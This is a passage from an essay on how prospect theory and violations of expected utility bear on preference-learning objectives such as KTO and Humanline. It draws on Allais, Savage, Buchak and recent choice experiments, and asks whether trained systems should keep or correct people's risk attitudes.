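KTO therefore keeps the reference point and a curve that flattens in both directions. Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the power function because it made training numerically unstable. They left out probability weighting because people do not see the full distribution of answers that a model might give. That is a fair reason, but leaving it out removes the part of the theory that explains the Allais paradox. The method also has no lottery in the usual sense, since the person who labels an answer sees the finished text and not the implied reward r.

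KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. People preferred answers from a KTO-trained model to the dataset's reference answers 72.9% of the time, compared with 62.1% for a DPO-trained model, in 214 comparisons each. But on a question-answering test in several languages, the KTO model scored 31.2 and the DPO model 36.5.

If KTO worked because it captured human attitudes, making it more human-like should help. Ethayarajh and colleagues varied its parts and measured performance on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks:

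| Version | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| Standard KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| Undesirable answers count twice as much | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| Desirable answers count twice as much | 43.0 | 45.3 |
| Value curve that bends the same way for gains and losses | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| Straight value curve | 42.0 | 6.1 |

The third row comes closest to the loss aversion that Tversky and Kahneman estimated, and it did worse than the standard version on both tests. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving desirable answers the same total weight as undesirable ones, or up to 1.5 times as much, although they suggest giving undesirable answers more weight for tasks such as preventing toxic answers. The best settings for most benchmarks therefore either have no loss aversion or weight gains more than losses.

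The S-shaped logistic curve clearly helps, but possibly for reasons unrelated to human psychology. With a straight line, training can keep lowering the loss by making an undesirable answer ever less likely. With the logistic curve, an answer far from the reference point has almost no further effect on training. At β(r − z₀) = 5, the effect is about one thirty-eighth of what it is at zero. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that KTO therefore ignores many mislabelled answers, but risks ignoring hard but correct ones too.

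They also argue that DPO and PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, already reflect human biases because both belong to a family they call human-aware losses. The definition is very broad. It requires a reference point and a value function that never decreases, but not loss aversion, an S-shape or probability weighting. Even the version with the straight curve, which scored only 6.1 on BIG-Bench Hard, satisfies it.

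Comparisons between answers cannot reveal the human reference point. Suppose two answers to the same prompt have scores of 3 and 1. Subtracting 4 from both scores changes none of the Bradley–Terry model's predictions, but it turns both answers from gains into losses if the reference point is zero. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove a general version of this. They also acknowledge that a value function for money gambles "is almost certainly different from how humans perceive the relative goodness of text".

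### Does adding probability weighting help?

In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) add the missing probability weighting. They wanted to explain why training on a model's own fresh answers (online training) usually works better than training on answers collected beforehand (offline training). They suggest that fresh answers better match people's distorted impression of what the model is likely to produce.

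Liu and colleagues start from the 1992 weighting function. A long answer has a tiny probability p, for which w(p) is close to p^γ. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or parts of words), so p^γ is also a product over tokens. A program can therefore imitate the distorted distribution by randomly rejecting tokens whose probability under the current policy is low relative to the reference model. In a limiting case, the rule is no longer random and keeps the ratio of the two probabilities within a fixed range. PPO and its relative GRPO, which scores several answers to a prompt against each other, already limit this ratio by "clipping" it. They conclude that clipping reproduces a human bias.

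Two steps weaken the connection to people. First, replacing an answer's weight with p^γ assumes that all the better answers (or worse ones, for losses) together have almost no probability. The weight then no longer depends on the answer's rank, although rank dependence was the main change from the 1979 theory to the 1992 one. Second, the limiting case removes γ, the human parameter. The random rule uses a distribution that depends on γ from the 1992 function, but to get a fixed range, the proof uses a more general distribution and lets its parameters grow without limit. The resulting range could be anything, and Liu and colleagues chose 0.22 to 4.48 because it worked best.

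The practical method makes two changes to an existing objective. It clips every token's probability ratio before calculating the loss, and it regularly updates the reference model to the policy from the previous training step. Liu and colleagues tested it on Llama3-8B-Instruct. The table shows how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to those of GPT-4 Turbo, after adjusting for length:

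| Objective | Offline | Offline with Humanline | Online | Online with Humanline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 17.4% | 22.2% | 22.5% | 22.8% |
| DPO | 18.1% | 24.8% | 25.0% | 26.8% |
| GRPO | 15.5% | 25.2% | 25.1% | 26.1% |

Humanline closed the gap between offline and online training, and the offline GRPO version trained over six times faster than the online one. But the gap remained with some data. When Liu and colleagues trained the larger Gemma2-27B with DPO on answers from a weaker model, Humanline raised the win rate from 48.6% to 56.3%, while online training reached 66.5%.

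These gains are useful, but they are poor evidence that the method captured how people perceive probability. Most of the improvement came from updating the reference model. Without those updates, the method performed as badly as ordinary offline training. Clipping was also necessary to match online training. Frequent updates keep the policy close to its reference, which could improve training regardless of how people perceive probability.

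The experiments also involved little human judgement. A reward model scored the training answers, and GPT-4.1 judged the results. In a second experiment, on mathematics problems, the reward depended on correctness and formatting. With Humanline, the researchers could collect new answers 64 times less often, and the model still solved 59.3% of the test problems, the same as with online training. Whether a mathematical answer is correct does not depend on anyone's attitude to risk. Liu and colleagues reply that models still reason in human language, but that does not explain why distorted probabilities would lead to correct answers. They also acknowledge assuming that people's perception of probability has the same shape for text as for money.

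In a better test, researchers could use lotteries to measure each participant's loss aversion and probability weighting. They could then train three models, one with the participant's own parameters, one with another person's and one with a curve that fits nobody. If participants preferred the first model's advice about risky choices, the human parameters would matter. If the curve that fits nobody did just as well, prospect theory would have been useful only as a source of ideas for a good training objective.

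## Should a learned objective keep the violations or correct them?

Developers have good reason to correct violations that depend only on how someone describes a lottery. The case for correcting the Allais pattern is weaker, because some economists and philosophers defend it as rational, and many people stick with these choices after seeing that they conflict with the independence axiom.

Experiments on choice cannot alone settle whether a learned objective should keep or correct violations of expected utility. A descriptive theory, such as TAX or cumulative prospect theory, predicts what people choose. By Birnbaum's definition, it has to explain those choices whether or not they are rational. A normative theory specifies which choices would be rational. A developer who uses a descriptive theory to interpret people's choices still has to decide whether the trained system should choose the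 same way.

### Savage's correction and Allais's defence

At a symposium in Paris in 1952, Allais put his problems to the statistician Leonard Savage, a leading defender of expected utility, and Savage's answers violated the theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory*, Savage decided on reflection that his preferences had been an error, comparable to a logical inconsistency in his beliefs. He imagined that a draw from 100 numbered tickets decided each lottery. With Allais's prizes, in millions of francs, his table looks like this:

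| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in A as in B, and the same in C as in D, so Savage thought they should not affect either choice. On the other eleven tickets, A pays the same as C, and B pays the same as D. He still preferred A to B, so he changed his other choice from D to C.

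Savage's table also splits the branches of the gambles so that they match, and in several experiments this splitting alone removed much of the Allais pattern or even reversed it. So we can't tell from Savage's change of mind whether the principle persuaded him or the new presentation changed what he wanted.

Allais thought one could support a theory of rational choice either by proving it from secure principles or by observing people who seem rational on other grounds. He accepted that a rational person's goals must be consistent and her means must suit them, but he argued that this requires only a consistent ranking of lotteries that respects stochastic dominance. He judged any further requirement by what sensible people do, and they often violate independence.

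The philosopher Lara Buchak developed this position more fully in her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*. Her risk-weighted expected utility has the same formula as rank-dependent utility, with a risk function r in place of the weighting function w, but she interprets the function differently. In prospect theory, w describes how people respond to probabilities, perhaps wrongly. In Buchak's theory, a person can understand the probabilities perfectly and still care how the outcomes are spread, for example by giving more importance to how badly things could go.

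Suppose that r(p) = p² and that nothing, 100 million and 500 million francs have utilities of 0, 1 and 2. The lotteries then have these values:

- A: 1
- B: 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × (2 − 1) = 0.990
- C: 0.11² × 1 = 0.012
- D: 0.10² × 2 = 0.020

This person chooses A and D. On Buchak's view, she is right not to ignore tickets 12 to 100, because they make A a certainty but leave C with only a small chance of winning. The same risk function doesn't produce the common ratio effect, because 0.20²/0.25² equals 0.80², so defending that effect requires a different risk function.

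In *Replies to Commentators*, Buchak responds to Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg, who point out that money is itself a gamble over the lives it might lead to, so even a sure 100 million involves risk. They argue that her theory has difficulty producing the Allais preferences once we allow for this.

Some defenders of expected utility accept Allais's choices but describe the outcomes in more detail. Getting nothing after turning down a certain fortune may be worse than getting nothing in a gamble that one expected to lose. If these are different outcomes with different utilities, choosing A and D no longer violates the theory. A reward function could represent this, but only if it depended on the options a person turned down as well as the money she received. But with enough such details, almost any choice fits expected utility.

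### Can a trader exploit someone who violates independence?

A well-known argument against violating independence is that a trader can lead the violator to a sure loss. Someone who shows the common ratio pattern, for example, prefers 3,000 Israeli pounds for sure to an 80% chance of 4,000, but prefers a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000.

1. She starts with a ticket that has a 25% chance of paying 3,000. For a fee of 10, the trader offers to replace it with a 20% chance of 4,000, and she accepts.
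2. The trader runs the new ticket in two stages. The draw that would have decided her old ticket gives her a 25% chance of continuing, and a further draw then gives her an 80% chance of 4,000.
3. If she gets through the first draw, the trader offers her 3,000 for sure in place of the second, for another 10. She accepts again.

She now wins 3,000 in exactly the cases where her original ticket would have paid it, but she has paid 10 if she loses and 20 if she wins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Hammond's more general 1988 proof. Anyone who doesn't maximise expected utility must either be inconsistent over time or care about something other than the consequences of her choices.

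The trader's scheme works only on someone who doesn't look ahead. A sophisticated chooser predicts that she will take the sure 3,000 later, sees that the first swap would only cost her money, and refuses it. She avoids the loss but misses the 20% chance of 4,000 that she wanted at the start. She would pay someone to stop her from switching later.

A resolute chooser makes the first swap and then turns down the sure 3,000, because that was her plan. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended this approach in 1990. Critics ask why a plan should bind her when she could now have something she likes better. One answer, which the economist Mark Machina gave in 1989, is that a risk she has already run can still matter to her.

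Someone who works backwards through the stages with the 1992 parameters never starts trading, because she values the two-stage ticket less than the one she already holds. But she would accept the same 20% chance if a single draw decided it, so her choices depend on the number of draws.

Each of these replies has a drawback, but together they show that violating independence need not lead to a sure loss. A trained system that keeps the Allais pattern would also need a way to handle plans. Resolute choice may be easier for a program than for a person, since developers can make the program commit to a plan. However, many training methods calculate the value of each step from the average value of what follows, and this shortcut assumes expected utility.

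### Which violations have defenders?

Even people who defend the Allais pattern have little reason to defend splitting effects. Buchak's formula gives the merged and split forms of a lottery the same value, and it never ranks a dominated lottery above the one that dominates it. Splitting a lottery's $50 branch changes neither the prizes nor their total probabilities, so it gives people little reason to change their preference.

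Regret offers one possible defence for choosing a dominated lottery. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, use an example in which a single draw decides both lotteries:

| Probability | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better lottery | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Worse lottery | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries have a 20% chance of €30, but the better one has a 42% chance of €9 and the worse one only 38%. Someone who picks the better lottery may end up with nothing and know that she could have had €30. Avoiding that regret is a reason to choose the worse lottery. This reason doesn't apply to the $96 problem when each lottery has its own urn, because splitting a branch then doesn't change the probability of any pair of prizes.

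A preference about the order of events is easier to defend, because real stages take time and people feel suspense while they wait. A developer could respect this preference when the stages are real and ignore it when only the description differs.

Violations of restricted branch independence also have a possible defence. Birnbaum and Bahra's students tended to switch from the safer urn to the riskier one when the shared prize rose from $2 to $98. With r(p) = p² and linear utility, Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility is 14.4 for the safer urn and 13.3 for the riskier one when the shared prize is $2, but 39.2 and 45.3 when it is $98. A cautious person who follows Buchak's theory could therefore make the same switch on purpose. Savage would still consider it an error because it violates independence.

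### What people do when they see the conflict

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested whether people agree with Savage. They showed 110 people, mostly students, a series of rules in which coloured circles stood for lotteries. Participants could let the experimenters apply each rule for them or choose for themselves, and their decision could affect their pay. Most wanted to follow independence (83%) and stochastic dominance (90%). Only about 11% wanted to follow rules that were the opposite of the standard axioms.

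Wanting to follow a rule did not make people more likely to do so. They broke rules they had selected 30% of the time and rules they had not selected 24% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. When a person's choices conflicted with a rule she had selected, the experimenters showed her both and let her change either, both or neither. Over the six standard rules, people changed only their choices to fit the rule in 47% of conflicts, dropped only the rule in 13% and left the conflict unresolved in 37%.

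The results differ greatly between rules, which the overall figures don't show. The table also includes an online experiment with 500 people that focused on independence. The rows do not add up to 100% because some people changed both or made changes that left a conflict.

| Rule | Number of conflicts | Changed choices | Dropped rule | Left conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
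| Branch independence | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Stochastic dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Opposite of independence | 29 | 24% | 28% | 38% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret a revised choice as a sign that the original was a mistake. But online participants revised their choices to fit independence no more often than to fit its opposite. Some may simply follow whichever rule they selected earlier. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the laboratory data rule by rule. People revised their choices clearly more often to fit the standard rule than to fit its opposite in only two cases, transitivity and the rule that adding a third lottery should not change the choice between two others.

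People who leave a conflict unresolved may not have a considered preference either. They left nearly half of the dominance conflicts unresolved, although choosing a dominated lottery is hard to defend. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may fail to see how the more complex rules apply, even after an explanation. Fatigue may also contribute, since in a version where choosing without a rule cost $1, people left 33% of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity to revise and 65% at their last.

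Herweg and colleagues changed the design because they suspected the odd opposite rules had made the standard ones look better. They left out the opposite rules, chose lotteries where regret could be a reason to break a rule, and let all 237 participants reconsider every choice. They called a violation intentional if the participant rejected the rule and kept violating it, and a mistake if the participant accepted the rule and changed their choices to follow it. About 70% of the clear cases were intentional and 30% were mistakes, but violations of dominance were evenly split.

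That experiment tested branch independence rather than the full independence axiom. Only 40% of participants wanted to follow branch independence, compared with 82% in Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory. Support for the rule seems to depend heavily on how experimenters present it. Herweg and colleagues also cite work by Humphrey and Kruse, whose participants often kept their original choices after reading arguments about those choices.

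### Options for developers

One option is to estimate how people distort probabilities and remove the distortion. For the delivery customer, a collision is as bad as a 1,000-second delay, so a corrected robot would accept a delay of at most 10 seconds to avoid a 1% chance of a collision, while she would accept 40 seconds. If she overestimates small risks, the robot corrects her mistake, but if she is cautious on purpose, it takes risks that she would refuse. The correction also depends on the model, since fitting TAX and cumulative prospect theory to the same choices can produce different utilities.

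Developers could instead keep her attitude to risk, but must then decide whether it applies to each trip or to all of them together. Over 1,000 trips on the short route, she can expect about ten collisions, which together are as bad as 10,000 seconds of delay. Accepting 40 seconds of delay on every trip to avoid them would add up to 40,000 seconds. If she applied the same weighting function to the total, she would accept only about 10 seconds per trip, because the total is fairly predictable. This calculation works only for collisions minor enough to add up like delays.

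Developers must also decide which part of the attitude to keep. Buchak's p² gives extra weight only to the worse outcomes. The 1992 function also gives extra weight to small chances of a large prize. A financial adviser trained to copy the median student would therefore recommend paying up to $14 for a 5% chance of $100.

Asking people only about sure outcomes avoids distorted probabilities, but their answers do not show which risks they would take. If developers then train the system to maximise the average score, they choose an attitude to risk for its users without asking them.

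Presenting lotteries in a standard form is meant to reduce the effects of description, and splitting both lotteries fully into branches prevents most dominated choices. However, the right way to split a lottery depends on the lottery it is compared with. Savage's table, for example, has to split a sure 100 million into three branches. Splitting also affects the Allais pattern, so the choice of form affects the attitude that developers want to measure. Developers could instead show each pair both split and unsplit, and ask people whose answers differ which one they stand by, but this would take at least twice as many comparisons.

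### Training people to fit the model

Developers could also change how people answer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tried this with a simple delivery game. Participants learned how many points each event was worth, then compared clips of a vehicle. The aim was to get them to judge clips either by partial return (the points earned in the clip) or by regret (how far the vehicle's decisions fell short of the best ones).

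Displaying either partial return or regret next to the clips moved people's answers towards the model based on that quantity. This is impractical in real preference learning, where nobody knows the true rewards in advance. Training people to calculate the quantity themselves also worked, with ten participants in each group. When participants then judged clips from a different game, training in partial return still had a clear effect, but training in regret did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret had tired people out.

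The easiest method was to change the question. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved answers slightly towards partial return. Asking which path showed better decision-making had no statistically significant effect. In a version of the game with random tunnels, neither of two reworded questions clearly moved answers towards its intended model, and one moved them towards regret instead. This was the only test in which chance affected the vehicle, and it had just ten people per group, so there is little evidence that the methods work for risky choices.

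Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they change how people express their preferences, not the underlying rewards. Their experiments cannot confirm this for people's own values, because the researchers assigned the rewards. The objection is more serious for risk, which the study did not address. A person's attitude to risk is part of what developers are trying to learn, so training her to average outcomes could replace her attitude with the developers' own.

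Some training avoids this problem. Raters can learn that two mutually exclusive 5% chances of the same prize make a 10% chance, whatever their attitude to risk. Teaching them to multiply each outcome's value by its probability and pick the option with the highest total does not avoid it, because it tells them to follow expected utility. A reward model might then fit their answers very well, but that would not be evidence that they want a system to take risks that way.
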